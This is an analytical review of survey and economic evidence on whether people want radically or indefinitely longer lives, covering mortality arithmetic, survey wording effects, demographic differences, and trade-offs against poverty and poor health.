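# Whether human values favour indefinite extension of life

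## What indefinite life extension means and how values can be measured

Life extension means using medicine or other technology to lengthen human life. The term covers small gains from better treatment of disease as well as radical life extension, which would let people live decades or centuries beyond today's normal span. Indefinite life extension, the most ambitious version, would remove any fixed biological limit on lifespan, though people could still die through accident, violence, disease or choice. Nobody can offer this yet. In *Bridging expectations and science*, a 2025 review of the longevity industry and the research behind it, Yu, Zeng and colleagues found no intervention that had proved effective or was ready for wide clinical use.

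Many arguments about the far future rely on the premise that people want to live as long as possible. Whether they do depends partly on the kind of longer life offered and partly on what counts as evidence that someone values it.

### Four kinds of longer life

Lifespan is the number of years a person lives, and healthspan is the number of those years spent free of serious disease or disability. A drug that keeps a frail patient alive for two more years adds to lifespan but may add nothing to healthspan. If a drug delays dementia from age 78 to 83 in someone who will die at 85 either way, it adds five years of healthspan and no lifespan. A somewhat longer life and a longer healthy life are therefore different goals, though many treatments would serve both.

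A life without ageing is a further step. In everyday speech, ageing means getting older, which happens to everybody at the same speed. Biologists usually mean senescence, the rise in the risk of death and the decline in function as an organism gets older. The biologist Owen Jones told Nautilus that all species age in the everyday sense but not all of them senesce. *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* notes that "biological age" has no agreed definition beyond this rise in risk and decline in function. Demographers therefore tend to work with deaths, which they can count. By that measure, a person who had stopped ageing at 20 would have the same risk of dying at 200 as at 20.

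That person would still die at some point. A life that cannot end would require that no fall, fire, infection or decision could ever be fatal. People use the word "immortality" for both. In a post on the ethics of life extension, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) attributes much of the confusion in the debate to people having different kinds of "immortal life" in mind.

### The hazard rate, with and without ageing

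The hazard rate is the chance of dying in a given year for someone alive at its start. In rich countries it is lowest at around age ten, climbs through adolescence, and from about 40 onwards follows a regular pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. In Gompertz's law the hazard at age *t* is

*m*(*t*) = α*e*^(β*t*)

where α sets the starting level and β sets how fast the risk grows. Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, put β at about 0.085 a year for American men in 2010–2019. The time in which the risk doubles is 0.69/β, which comes to just over eight years.

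Because an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, a medical advance that prevented half of all deaths at every adult age would add only about eight years to an adult life. A person of 68 would then face the risk that a person of 60 faces now. Large gains would require slowing the rate at which the risk grows with age.

Official US figures show how steep that growth is. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) calculates what would happen to 100,000 newborns if the death rates of 2024 applied throughout their lives. Their life expectancy is 79.0 years. Half are still alive at 83, and 2.1% reach 100. The last column below adds a hypothetical case in which a person's risk of death stays for ever at its level at the age shown.

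| Age | Risk of dying within the year | Average years left at 2024 death rates | Average years left if the risk stopped rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,400 | 59.7 | 1,400 |
| 40 | 1 in 457 | 41.0 | 457 |
| 60 | 1 in 114 | 23.6 | 114 |
| 80 | 1 in 22 | 9.4 | 22 |
| 90 | 1 in 7 | 4.6 | 7 |

The arithmetic behind the last column is simple. If the yearly hazard is a constant *h*, life expectancy is 1/*h*, for the same reason that it takes six rolls of a die, on average, to get a six. The share of people still alive after *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). Setting that share to one half gives the median, the age by which half of them have died, as 0.69/*h*. At a hazard of 1 in 1,400 the mean is 1,400 years and the median about 970. The mean is the larger of the two because a few people would be lucky for a very long time and pull the average up. (With ageing it is the other way round: the American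 median of 83 is above the mean of 79, since early deaths drag the average down and nobody lives long enough to compensate.)

People who did not age would have long but finite lives. If their risk of death stayed at 1 in 1,400 a year, about 93% would survive their first century and 49% their first thousand years. About 3% would be alive after 5,000 years and fewer than one in a thousand after 10,000.

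The figure of 1,400 years also appears in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on when to launch AI systems far more capable than humans. Bostrom takes yearly mortality among healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries to be 0.05–0.08%, mostly from external causes, and assumes that rejuvenation medicine could keep everyone's mortality at that level. The result is sensitive to how dangerously people live. About 1 in 970 American men aged 20 die each year, compared with about 1 in 2,600 women. If those rates never changed, the men would live under a thousand years on average and the women well over two thousand.

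It is tempting to say that accidents and violence are what remains once ageing is gone, and one standard formula does encourage the thought. The Gompertz–Makeham model, which *Male mortality rates mirror mortality rates of older females* fits to national death rates from age 30, adds to the growing term a constant *c* for the part of mortality that does not depend on age:

*h*(*t*) = *c* + *ae*^(*bt*)

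If *b* falls to zero, the hazard stays at *c* + *a*. But the constant is not the same as death from outside causes. Sorci and Faivre (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death*, point out that some inherited diseases, which are internal causes, kill in early childhood, while the outcome of an infection, an external cause, depends on the body's capacity to repair damage, which can change with age. A treatment that stopped ageing would probably prevent many deaths from pneumonia and heart disease, but few from car crashes.

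Nature has at least one animal that fits the constant-hazard case. Jones, Scheuerlein and colleagues, in *Diversity of ageing across the tree of life*, compared 46 species and found that the risk of death for *Hydra magnipapillata*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, is the same at all adult ages. They estimated that 5% of adults would still be alive after 1,400 years in the laboratory. The match with the human figure is a coincidence, because 1,400 years is here the age that one in twenty would reach and not the average. A constant hazard that leaves 5% alive after 1,400 years is about 1 in 470 a year, close to that of an American aged 40. What makes the hydra so long-lived is that its risk never goes up. (Why most animals do age is a question for evolutionary theory.)

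An unageing life must eventually end unless the risk of death keeps falling, and falls fast enough that the total risk over all future time is finite. A person whose annual risk starts at 1 in 1,400 and halves every century would have roughly a 90% chance of never dying. That would require a world that kept getting safer without limit, and death would still be possible at every moment. Indefinite life extension removes ageing as a cause of death but leaves the other causes in place, so it guarantees neither ever-increasing safety nor immortality.

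### What "human values" could mean

A claim that human values favour longer life can rest on four different things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Stated preferences, or what people say they would choose, are the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers ask respondents how long they would like to live, or have them choose between imaginary lives that differ in length and conditions. Respondents don't face the consequences of their answers, and a small change in the question, such as whether it promises good health, may change what they imagine.

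Revealed preferences are the preferences people show through their choices. Economists infer them from the pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, from spending on safety and medical care, and from habits such as smoking. These choices have real consequences, which makes them harder to dismiss as evidence. However, they concern small changes in risk or a few extra years. Nobody can buy a life without ageing, so economists can only extrapolate from these choices to what people would give up to live for centuries.

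A third meaning is informed preference, which is what people would want if they understood the options and had thought them through. Researchers cannot observe it, but they can get nearer to it by giving people facts and time to think, then asking again. Some of the facts relevant to living 1,000 years are unavailable, however, because no one has done it.

Finally, there is wellbeing, meaning what is good for a person whether or not they want it. A survey can't determine this without a theory of what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree over whether that is pleasant experience, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge.

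A bet that Bostrom describes shows how what a person says, what she chooses, what she endorses on reflection and what is good for her can conflict. Suppose a woman with 40 years left to live says that she wants to live as long as possible. She is offered a fair coin toss. On heads her remaining life doubles and she gets one bonus year, 81 years in all, and on tails she dies immediately. The bet would raise her expected remaining life from 40 years to 40.5, so if "as long as possible" meant the greatest expected number of years, she should accept. Bostrom thinks that few people would take an even bet of this kind, and that they may refuse even with the bonus year. If she refuses too, her choice conflicts with what she said, at least on that reading of it. After a week of thought she might decide that her statement was careless and that the next 40 years matter more to her than the 40 after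 them, or she might decide that she had panicked and wish she had taken the bet. Neither conclusion settles what would be good for her. The toss is very slightly in her interest if every year of her life would be equally good and wellbeing simply adds up, but against her interest if later years would add less. A researcher who reported only one of these four findings as "what she values" would omit three others that might contradict it.

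### Endless life and the option to continue

Even with the type of evidence settled, "wanting to live longer" is ambiguous between at least three desires.

The most ordinary wish for more life is the wish not to die yet, and it renews itself. A person can want another ten years at 60, again at 70 and again at 80 without ever wanting to live for ever. Wanting more life at every age is different from wanting a life with no end, and a person may want the first but reject the second. Altshuler (2015), in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, argues that philosophical disputes about immortality depend partly on different senses of "desire", one of which is this normal desire to continue living.

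Someone may instead want to live for ever. Because this is a wish for the whole of an endless life, judging it means considering all of that life, including the parts millions of years away. If the life truly cannot end, the person living it also cannot choose to die, however it turns out.

The third desire is for the option to continue, with no deadline and the freedom to decide when to stop. Somebody can want this while expecting to use only a century or two of it. Each person's choice to stop adds to the population's hazard rate. Suppose that people who do not age run the usual 1 in 1,400 risk of dying each year, and that 1 in 200 of them also chooses to die each year. Their life expectancy would be 175 years, an eighth of the 1,400 they could expect if nobody chose to die, even though everyone had indefinite life extension. Wanting the option is therefore weak evidence about how long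 people would want to live, and people who reject endless life may not want to die at the usual age either, so their answer is only weak evidence that they do.

### Whose years count

All of this concerns what one person wants or what is good for that person. Comparing whole populations also requires deciding whose lives count, and philosophers disagree about this. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On the *impersonal total view*, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. Suppose a society can either give a living woman 80 more good years or bring about the birth of a child who will have 80 equally good years. Either choice adds 80 life-years (a life-year is one year lived by one person). On the total view, counting only those years, the two choices are equally good.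 On the person-affecting view, extending the woman's life is better, because if the child is never born, there is nobody for whom that is worse. Writers define the person-affecting view slightly differently. Bostrom, for example, uses the term for a perspective that counts only people who exist now, which also excludes future people who will be born whatever anyone decides.

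## How long people say they want to live

When pollsters ask Americans what age they would like to reach, most name an age somewhat above the usual lifespan. Questions about a life without ageing get much less consistent answers, and both supporters and critics of life extension can find a survey that supports their view. Two American surveys from the 2010s show this inconsistency.

### Two surveys that disagree

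Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) reports a telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of American adults. Before mentioning life extension, interviewers asked people how long they would like to live if they could choose. The median answer was 90, about 11 years above American life expectancy at the time. Only 9% named an age above 100, and 4% an age above 120. Later in the interview, 2,012 respondents were told that new medical treatments might slow the ageing process and let the average person live to at least 120. Asked whether they would want such treatments, 56% said no and 38% said yes, yet 68% thought that most other people would want them. Just over half (51%) thought the treatments would be bad for society, and 41% thought they would be good for it.

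*Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey of 1,000 people, run through the company Ask Your Target Market. Each person chose between living to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely in three scenarios: body and mind both stayed young, only the mind did, or only the body did. When both stayed young, 797 people chose 120 or longer. Of those 797, 53.1% chose to live indefinitely, which is about 42% of everyone surveyed.

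In their review of the longevity industry, Yu and colleagues give the 53.1% alongside the 79.7% who chose 120 or longer, as if both were shares of all respondents. This makes a large minority for unlimited life look like a majority. They also write that 65.3% preferred to stop at 85 "without health guarantees", but that figure comes from the scenarios with partial youth, which guaranteed a young mind or a young body while the other declined.

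### How much of the gap health explains

Donner and colleagues believe people turn down a long life because they wrongly picture it as a long period of frailty. The telephone survey lends this some support. Pew Research Center deliberately left vague how healthy people would be at 120, so respondents had to imagine this for themselves. At the start of the interview, 9% said they wanted to live past 100, but 38% wanted treatment that would take them to 120 once they had heard about it. The mention of slower ageing may have changed how they pictured a long life.

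The best test of the explanation is one that Donner and colleagues ran themselves. They repeated their question with 1,500 people on Google Surveys, and 74.4% wished to live to 120 or longer with a guarantee of good health, compared with 57.4% without one. So the guarantee made a difference, but only of 17 percentage points. (The paper's abstract puts the effect of stipulating good health at "an order of magnitude". In this sample it was a factor of 1.3.)

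Even without the guarantee of health, 57.4% of these respondents wanted to live to 120, and with it 74.4% did. Only 38% of the telephone respondents wanted treatment to live that long. The guarantee therefore accounts for 17 of the 36 points between 38% and 74.4%. The rest must come from differences in who answered and in the exact question they were asked.

The swing in the original survey was larger partly because the alternatives were a sharp mind in a failing body and a failing mind in a fit body. Either may be worse than ordinary old age, so turning down 120 years of it is weak evidence about what people think of a long life in general. The 65.3% who chose 85 is also hard to interpret. The paper's significance test covers the same number of people, 653, who are described as having answered 85 in one partial scenario *or* the other. If the 65.3% comes from that count, the share in each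 scenario was probably lower. Respondents also saw all three scenarios, so they could easily guess that health was supposed to change their answer.

The ages on offer also affected the answers. The list jumped from 85 to 120, so anyone who wanted to reach 100 had to pick an age 15 years too low or 20 years too high. When Pew Research Center (2025) let 8,750 adults type in any age from 0 to 200, 47% named an age inside that gap, between 90 and 119, and only 7% named 120 or more. A list can also push answers down. In Verasight's *More Americans pick 90 or older as the right age to die* (2026), the highest of six options was "90 or older". Of 1,000 Americans, 44.6% chose it, but the survey didn't record how many had 92 in mind and how many had 150.

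Open-ended questions avoid this problem, and their results have been stable. Pew Research Center found a median desired lifespan of 90 years in 2009, 2013 and 2025. The mean fell from 103 in 2013 to 91 in 2025, but that is no sign that Americans have lost interest in long lives, because a few very large answers can raise a mean, and the 2025 form rejected any number above 200.

Both of Donner's samples came from commercial online services, which do not draw people at random from the whole population. Pew had also used one of these services, Google's, to test its wording before the 2013 survey, and described the respondents as a convenience sample. Donner and colleagues also found that people with some interest in science were much more likely to switch from 85 to a longer life if they could have full youth (445 of 622 did so, against 13 of the 31 with no such interest). A panel with unusually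 many people interested in science would therefore choose longer lives than the general population would.

Some of the authors had an interest in the result. The paper lists the Health Extension Foundation in Seattle among their affiliations and ends by calling for more public funding for ageing research. They declared that they had no commercial or financial conflict of interest, and they published the individual answers, so readers can check the counts. The ties matter more for the design than for the counts, because people who hoped to show a demand for long life chose which ages to offer respondents.

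The telephone questionnaire, by contrast, may have made people less likely to say they wanted life-extending treatments. Earlier in the interview, respondents had to say whether the growing world population would be a major problem, and 61% said it would. They also had to judge whether the treatments would be good or bad for society before saying whether they wanted them for themselves. Of those who thought the treatments would be good for society, 71% wanted them, compared with 13% of those who thought they would be bad. Some of the 56% who said no may have been thinking of society rather than themselves.

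Others may have objected to the treatments rather than the extra years. Two-thirds of respondents expected scientists to offer the treatments before fully understanding their effects on health, and 58% called them "fundamentally unnatural".

Oddly, 38% of respondents wanted the treatments, but 68% thought that most people would. Donner and colleagues suggest that respondents may expect other people to be healthier in a long old age than they would be themselves. Respondents may also be more candid when they talk about others, or may overestimate how many people want to live that long. The survey doesn't show which explanation is correct. But if respondents were right about other people, many of those who said no would say yes when the time came.

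### Five ways of asking about "forever"

Living to 120 is a limited request. Questions about living forever show the effect of wording even more clearly.

YouGov's *Burials* (2019) reports the polling company's November 2018 online survey of 1,215 Americans, which was mostly about funerals. Respondents first chose the statement they agreed with most. Nineteen percent chose "I want to live forever", 42% wanted to live longer than a normal lifespan but not forever, 23% did not want to live longer than normal, and 15% did not know. The statements did not include a guarantee of good health.

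Advocates took this as good news. In *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, Milova added the 19% to the 42% and compared the total of more than 60% with the 38% from 2013 to argue that support had jumped in five years. She concedes that the questions differed, but this difference invalidates the comparison, because someone who hopes to live to 95 wants "longer than a normal lifespan" but may not want medical treatment to reach 120.

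In *Who wants to live forever?*, Barnett and Helphrey (2021) asked a more specific question, whether people would take a pill, developed by doctors, that would let them live forever at their current age. Of about 900 American adults, 33% said they would, 42% said they would not, and 25% were unsure. The shares were similar among the 593 young adults, the 272 people aged 60 to 84 and the 46 people aged 85 or over, even though the pill would keep a student at a student's age and a woman of 87 at 87. With only 46 people in the oldest group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference between that group and the others. When asked at what age they would like to live forever, older respondents named older ages. Barnett and Helphrey point out that young adults who took such a pill might never reach the ages that older people like best.

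The share of Britons who said they wanted to live forever differed widely between two YouGov surveys that worded the question differently. Both questions assumed an end to ageing and a sound body and mind. In *One in six Britons want to live forever* (2018), YouGov asked how long respondents would want to live under those conditions. Only 17% chose forever, and 40% did not want to live past 100. In *Will it be possible to live forever?*, YouGov asked whether people would like to live forever if they could stop ageing, keep their body at the age they most desired and keep their mental abilities. 41% said yes and 42% said no.

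| Survey | What respondents would keep | Choices | Share for no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donner and colleagues, US | Young body and mind | 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely | 42% |
| YouGov, Britain, undated | Body at the age they most desired, and mental abilities | Forever or not | 41% |
| Barnett and Helphrey, US | Their current age | Take the pill or not | 33% |
| YouGov, US, 2018 | No promise | Forever, longer than normal, or no longer than normal | 19% |
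| YouGov, Britain, 2018 | Good physical and mental health, without ageing | Several lengths of life, including forever | 17% |

The two British results can both be right, because the surveys asked different questions. A yes-or-no question measures how many people would take endless life over the life they can expect now, while a question with several lengths measures how many prefer endless life to all the other options. Somebody whose first choice is 300 years might well accept "forever" if the only alternative were to die at 85. In the 2018 survey, 24% wanted to live for more than a century but not forever, and 17% chose forever. Together they make up 41%, the same share who said yes to the simpler question. The match may be a coincidence, since the samples were different, but it fits the idea that most people who want more than a century would take an endless life if they could not have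 a long finite one.

### Newer surveys from the United States, Russia and Singapore

The most recent American evidence suggests that stopping ageing appeals to more people than adding years. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 adults commissioned by National Geographic. If they could, 61% would pause their biological age at a particular year. 64% would choose a shorter life, with their remaining years free of physical and mental decline, over a longer life with frailty. At least a quarter of respondents must have given both answers.

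Pausing one's age would add far more years than the treatment that most Americans turned down in 2013. At 2024 death rates, a person who stopped ageing at 40 could expect to live another 457 years. Probably few of the 61% had worked this out. They were probably thinking of what they would avoid by not ageing, whereas a question about living to 120 draws attention to the number. The preference for a shorter life without decline fits this reading, but it doesn't show whether the same people would choose a longer life without decline, because that was not one of the options.

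For *Увеличение продолжительности жизни*, the Russian polling organisation FOM interviewed 1,500 people at home in July 2026 and asked what advantages humanity would gain if average life expectancy rose to, say, 120 or 150. Of the respondents, 68% could think of no advantage or gave no answer, so the figure combines people who see no benefit with people who had nothing to say. The drawbacks people named included overpopulation (13%), illness and frailty (12%) and the burden on the pension system (7%). These percentages are low for an open question, which suggests that many Russians had no settled view.

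FOM asked about everybody, and answers about everybody are a poor guide to what people want for themselves. In the National Geographic survey, 41% of Americans thought that society would benefit if people could live beyond 150, a smaller share than would pause their own age. But concern for society can favour long lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey in which 198 members of the British public compared imaginary populations. Most preferred fewer people who lived to 100 over many more who lived to 75.

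The strongest evidence against the health explanation comes from Singapore. For *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) preregistered their methods and sent interviewers door to door across the city in 2024. Their analysis covers 2,003 adults. Respondents had to imagine that they could keep their body and mind in the best condition forever, and then say how many years they would choose to live. About 65% chose 60 to 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120.

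Rosenthal and colleagues modelled their question on the one by Donner and colleagues but got very different results. At most 35% of the Singaporeans wanted to live to 120 or longer, compared with almost 80% of the Americans. The Singaporean figure is an upper limit because the two surveys' answer bands don't match exactly. It includes everyone who chose "more than 90 years and up to 120", some of whom may have wanted to live to less than 120.

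The authors think culture may explain the difference, citing an earlier study in which Americans and Germans tended to want longer lives than people in Hong Kong and Taiwan. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* also found low answers in Japan, where 1,500 people in a 2018 internet survey wanted to live to 77.1 on average, below the country's life expectancy for either sex. Wanting a shorter life was associated with worries about money, illness, loss of independence and loneliness in old age.

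Differences in method may also explain the gap. The Singapore survey reached people at their front doors instead of through an online panel. Its list of ages included a band for ordinary lifespans, which a person with no strong views could choose without much thought, and had no option to live indefinitely. To separate culture from method, researchers would have to ask random samples in both countries the same question with the same list of ages.

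### Differences by sex, age and religion

The most consistent difference is between men and women. Men were more willing to have treatment to reach 120 in the 2013 telephone survey (43% against 34%), more willing to take the pill, and more likely to choose forever in all three YouGov surveys. In Singapore, women wanted shorter lives than men. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) puts the average desired age at 93 for men and 88 for women, although American women live about five years longer than men. But the median ideal age in 2013 was about the same for both sexes, and Milova mentions a 2012 Russian survey in which men and women gave similar answers about life extension.

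One explanation for men's greater support for indefinite life extension is that women are on average more religious and more often expect a life after death. *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* tests this in four studies with 5,000 undergraduates in total. Men supported indefinite life extension more in all four, and women believed more in an afterlife. Religiosity and attitudes towards science each explained part of the gap in support.

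The effect of age depends on the question. In 2013, 42% of Americans under 50 wanted treatment to reach 120, compared with 34% of those aged 50 or over. But when Americans named the age they wanted to reach, the young chose lower ages. The median was 85 among people under 30, and younger adults were about three times as likely as those over 65 to want to die by 78. Old age may seem worse to the young, while people who reach it may raise the age they hope for. In the British survey with several lengths of life, 23% of people aged 25 to 34 chose to live forever, compared with 10% of those aged 65 or over. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) also found that the wish to live indefinitely in good health declined with age. But age made no detectable difference to the answers in Singapore or to people's willingness to take the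 pill.

Religion makes less difference than one might expect if people saw heaven as an alternative to a longer life on Earth. Among Americans in 2013, 39% of those who believed in life after death wanted treatment to reach 120, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Religious and non-religious Britons were about equally willing to live forever in the yes-or-no survey. The gaps between some groups were larger. In the United States, 28% of white evangelical Protestants wanted the treatment, compared with 47% of Black Protestants. Among white evangelicals, 22% of those who went to church every week wanted it, compared with 40% of those who went less often.

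Among Black Americans, however, religion seems to increase interest in life extension. Rice University's *Religion boosts interest in life extension for Black but not white Americans* describes research by the sociologist Jacqui Frost and colleagues, who found more interest among Black Americans than among white Americans, and the most among more religious Black Americans. Frost thinks the belief that science and religion are compatible plays a part. White respondents tended to give personal reasons for their interest, such as seeing the future, while Black and Hispanic respondents more often mentioned time with family or contributing to society.

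Desired lifespan does not simply rise with life expectancy, either. In 2025, Black Americans gave the highest average desired age of four ethnic groups (95) but had the lowest life expectancy (74). Asian Americans gave the lowest desired age (85) but had the highest life expectancy (also 85).

### What people past 100 want

Most of these respondents were guessing about an old age they had not reached. Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues (2021), in *To Live or Die*, analysed interviews with 121 Portuguese centenarians, who were asked what age they would like to live to and whether they longed for death. Among them, 31.4% wanted to live longer, 30.6% did not, and 38% took no clear position, mostly because they thought the matter was in God's hands.

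The centenarians who wanted to live longer had modest hopes. One hoped for another month or two, another wanted to reach 103, and others were waiting for a grandchild's graduation or a new great-grandchild. A few wanted more time only if they did not become bedridden or a burden. Among those who did not want to live longer, some spoke of pain and dependence, but many spoke of boredom, uselessness and loneliness. One went out for coffee and no longer knew anybody there. Those who wanted more time tended to rate their health as good and to have less pain, and were more likely to have somebody to confide in.

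These interviews raise problems for both sides of the argument. Younger people who say they would not want to live past 100 may be underestimating how they will feel, because almost a third of the centenarians wanted to keep living despite their ailments. On the other hand, a drug that kept the body young would not by itself cure boredom or bring back friends who had died, though it might help indirectly if those friends had taken it too. The sample also favours robust people, because the researchers could include only centenarians who were able to answer and had no severe cognitive impairment. People who had lost the will to live in their eighties may not have survived to take part, as other studies have linked the will to live with survival among older people.

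Having a centenarian as a close relative does not seem to discourage people from wanting to live to 100. Araújo and colleagues cite a study of 115 close relatives of centenarians, in which 56.5% wanted to reach that age. In two Finnish studies of older people in general, the figures were 33% and 37%. The relatives attached conditions, such as a clear mind, independence and somebody to look after them. They might expect to inherit a long life, which would make the question less hypothetical for them than for most people.

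### Unlimited life as a survey answer

Nobody knows what a life of 500 years would be like, whereas a centenarian who would like another year has a rough idea of what it would involve. There is also some evidence that people cannot tell one enormous lifespan from another when they imagine it. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, Tausen, Csordas and Macrae (2020) told participants to suppose that they could grow older without physical or mental decline. Some then pictured themselves at 120 or 150, and a control group did so at their present age. A second study used the ages 201 and 501. People could imagine these scenes vividly, but they felt less connected to their imagined selves than the control group did. They felt no less connected at 501 than at 201.

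If ages 201 and 501 feel equally remote, a respondent who chooses "indefinitely" over "150" may not be expressing a preference about the years in between. The one exception to the loss of connection came in a third study, where members of a community of life-extension supporters still felt connected to themselves at 180. They may have thought about it more, or people who easily identify with a distant future self may be more likely to become supporters. If the first explanation is right, public opinion might shift as the idea becomes familiar. In 2013, Americans who had heard at least a little about radical life extension were more likely to want treatment than those who had heard nothing (45% against 32%), but they may have heard about it because they were already interested.

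For ordinary lifespans, how long people say they want to live has some connection with how long they live. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* followed Japanese adults for 25 years and found that those who wanted shorter lives were more likely to die during the study, including from cancer and suicide. Unhealthy habits explained part of the association, and poor health may also have led people both to want shorter lives and to die sooner. No comparable study has tested what people say about living for centuries. In Singapore, the number of years people wanted was unrelated to their willingness to take medicines that might optimise their health, although the researchers presented those medicines as good for health rather than as a way to live longer.

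The questions in the table also leave out whether a person who chose "forever" could later change her mind. Two people who both want the option to keep living could therefore give opposite answers if one took "forever" more literally than the other.

In the general-population surveys described here, support for a life without limit never rose above 42%, even with a promise of youth. These results rule out the idea that almost everyone wants unlimited life when offered it. They are much weaker evidence that most people would refuse it in practice, since someone who rejects living forever at 40 might still want another ten years at 90.

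Donner and colleagues cite a project in which 394 volunteers from crowdsourcing and citizen-science communities said whether they wanted to live "as long as possible", the phrase closest to the assumption behind many arguments about the far future. Of these volunteers, 175 said definitely and 97 said probably, or 69% in total. Such volunteers are not typical of the public, and a person who hopes to reach 95 could agree with the phrase as readily as one who hopes to reach 9,500.

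## What people would trade for more years: health, money and children

A respondent can tell a pollster that she wants to live to 120 without giving anything up. If living longer requires a sacrifice, such as poverty or a life without children, her answer shows how much she wants the extra years compared with everything else she cares about. A person who wanted above all to live as long as possible would accept almost any sacrifice. Most people would sacrifice something for more life, but far less than that.

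### Extra years in poverty

Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, asked whether people would accept a lower standard of living in exchange for extra years. They surveyed nearly 20,000 people online through YouGov in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents imagined that they had a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years, and that a drug with no side effects could delay their death. The drug was free at first, then cost half of their household income for the rest of their lives, and finally cost so much that they would have to live below their country's poverty line.

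| Price of the drug | Definitely interested | Not interested at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 65% | 8% |
| Half of household income for life | 26% | 27% |
| Life below the poverty line | 16% | 53% |

The remaining respondents were "potentially interested". More than nine in ten people had at least some interest in the free drug, whereas only 38% of Americans in 2013 wanted a treatment that would let them live to 120. Refusing the drug meant dying within 20 years at most, so people may have seen it as saving their lives rather than adding extra years.

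The survey also gave each person a series of yes-or-no choices with specific numbers, to find out how many extra years would make up for the lost income. One person might choose between 10 more years on her present income and 15 years in poverty. The survey randomly set how long she had left without the drug and how many years the drug added.

The analysis counts a year at a person's present standard of living as 1. The unknown quantity, θ, is the share of that value that a year loses if she spends it in poverty. A person with *D* years left, who could have *N* more, is better off taking the drug if

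(*D* + *N*)(1 − θ) > *D*, or equivalently θ < *N*/(*D* + *N*)

In the choice between 10 years and 15, *N*/(*D* + *N*) is 5/15, or one third. Anyone who takes the drug has a θ below one third, and anyone who refuses it has a θ of at least one third. Because different people faced different numbers, Decerf and colleagues could work out how θ was distributed in each country.

Their estimates of θ from the poverty question range from 0.51 to 0.97, depending on the country, the choice of mean or median, and whether later years count for less. At θ = 0.5, a person with ten years left would need 20 years in poverty to be equally well off, which is two years in poverty for each year of life gained. This gives the paper's main result, that people would accept at most about two years in poverty for each extra year of life. At 0.75, the benchmark Decerf and colleagues use, she would need 40 years in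 poverty, or 1.33 for each of the 30 years gained.

The median for the whole sample was higher still, at 0.95 (the mean was 0.71). Taken literally, a θ of 0.95 means that 20 years in poverty are worth no more than one year out of it. In the 2025 wave, which covered Colombia, Indonesia and the United States, fewer than half of respondents took the drug even when it increased remaining life from four years to 44.

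It is hard to believe that most people would rather die in four years than be poor for 44. Some may have refused for the sake of their families, since the whole household would become poor. When the survey asked people to explain their answers about losing half their income, the effect on their family was among the most common reasons for refusing. Others may have overestimated how bad poverty would be, although showing respondents pictures of a household below the poverty line made little difference to their answers. The lowest estimates came from Nigeria, the poorest country in the survey, where the median was 0.64. Richer respondents were less willing than poorer ones to become poor, as one would expect, since they would lose more.

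The half-income question gives lower figures. Among people who said that losing half their income would make them poor, the median θ was 0.56. Decerf and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, partly because these people already had below-typical incomes and partly because some may have planned to make up the loss by working more.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and the online samples were better educated than the general population, though reweighting the answers for education changed little. The wording may also have mattered, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and these questions asked about giving things up to gain years. A separate question avoided this by comparing two whole lives, one in poverty until 75 and one free from poverty until 50. It found that 67% of respondents thought people in their country would choose the shorter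 life, but this measures their beliefs about others.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether people would want to live for centuries, because the drug never added more than 40 years and was not described as stopping ageing. But the answers do contradict the idea that people put survival before everything else, since someone who did would take the drug whatever they had to give up, even for one extra year.

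### Giving up years for better health

Health economists use a similar trade in which poor health takes the place of poverty. In a time trade-off, a respondent compares a longer life in poor health with a shorter life in good health, and the interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the two seem equally good. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* (Stalmeier and Roudijk, 2024) gives the example of someone who finds ten years in a wheelchair as good as seven years in full health. She would give up three of the ten years to avoid the wheelchair, so she values a year in it at 0.7, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Multiplying such values by the years a treatment adds gives quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to compare treatments for different diseases.

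The division is valid only if the respondent values all years equally. If she values distant years less, the three she gives up are worth less than three-tenths of the total to her, because they come last, so 0.7 is too low.

It also assumes that if a year in some state of health is worth having, ten years in it are worth ten times as much. That fails for many people when the state is very bad. In interviews with Australian adults, *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* found that almost half would accept very poor health for a while rather than die immediately, but preferred a shorter time in it to a longer one. The point beyond which more time made the life worse for them ranged from three months to two years.

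Most people who do a time trade-off give up some years of life for better health. Van Nooten, van Exel and colleagues (2015), in *“Married with children” the influence of significant others in TTO exercises*, asked 1,067 Dutch adults under 66 about three health states, each lasting ten years. On average they gave up 3.2 years to avoid the mildest state and 5.6 to avoid the worst. Asked directly, 56% said they would choose a shorter life in good health over a longer one in poorer health.

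*Patient Perspectives of Quality Compared to Quantity of Life Regarding Orbital Exenteration* reports on an operation that removes the eye and the tissue around it. To avoid the operation, patients would give up an average of 3.2 years out of ten, but a minority (21.6%) would not give up any time. The same patients would accept an average risk of death of 41% to avoid it.

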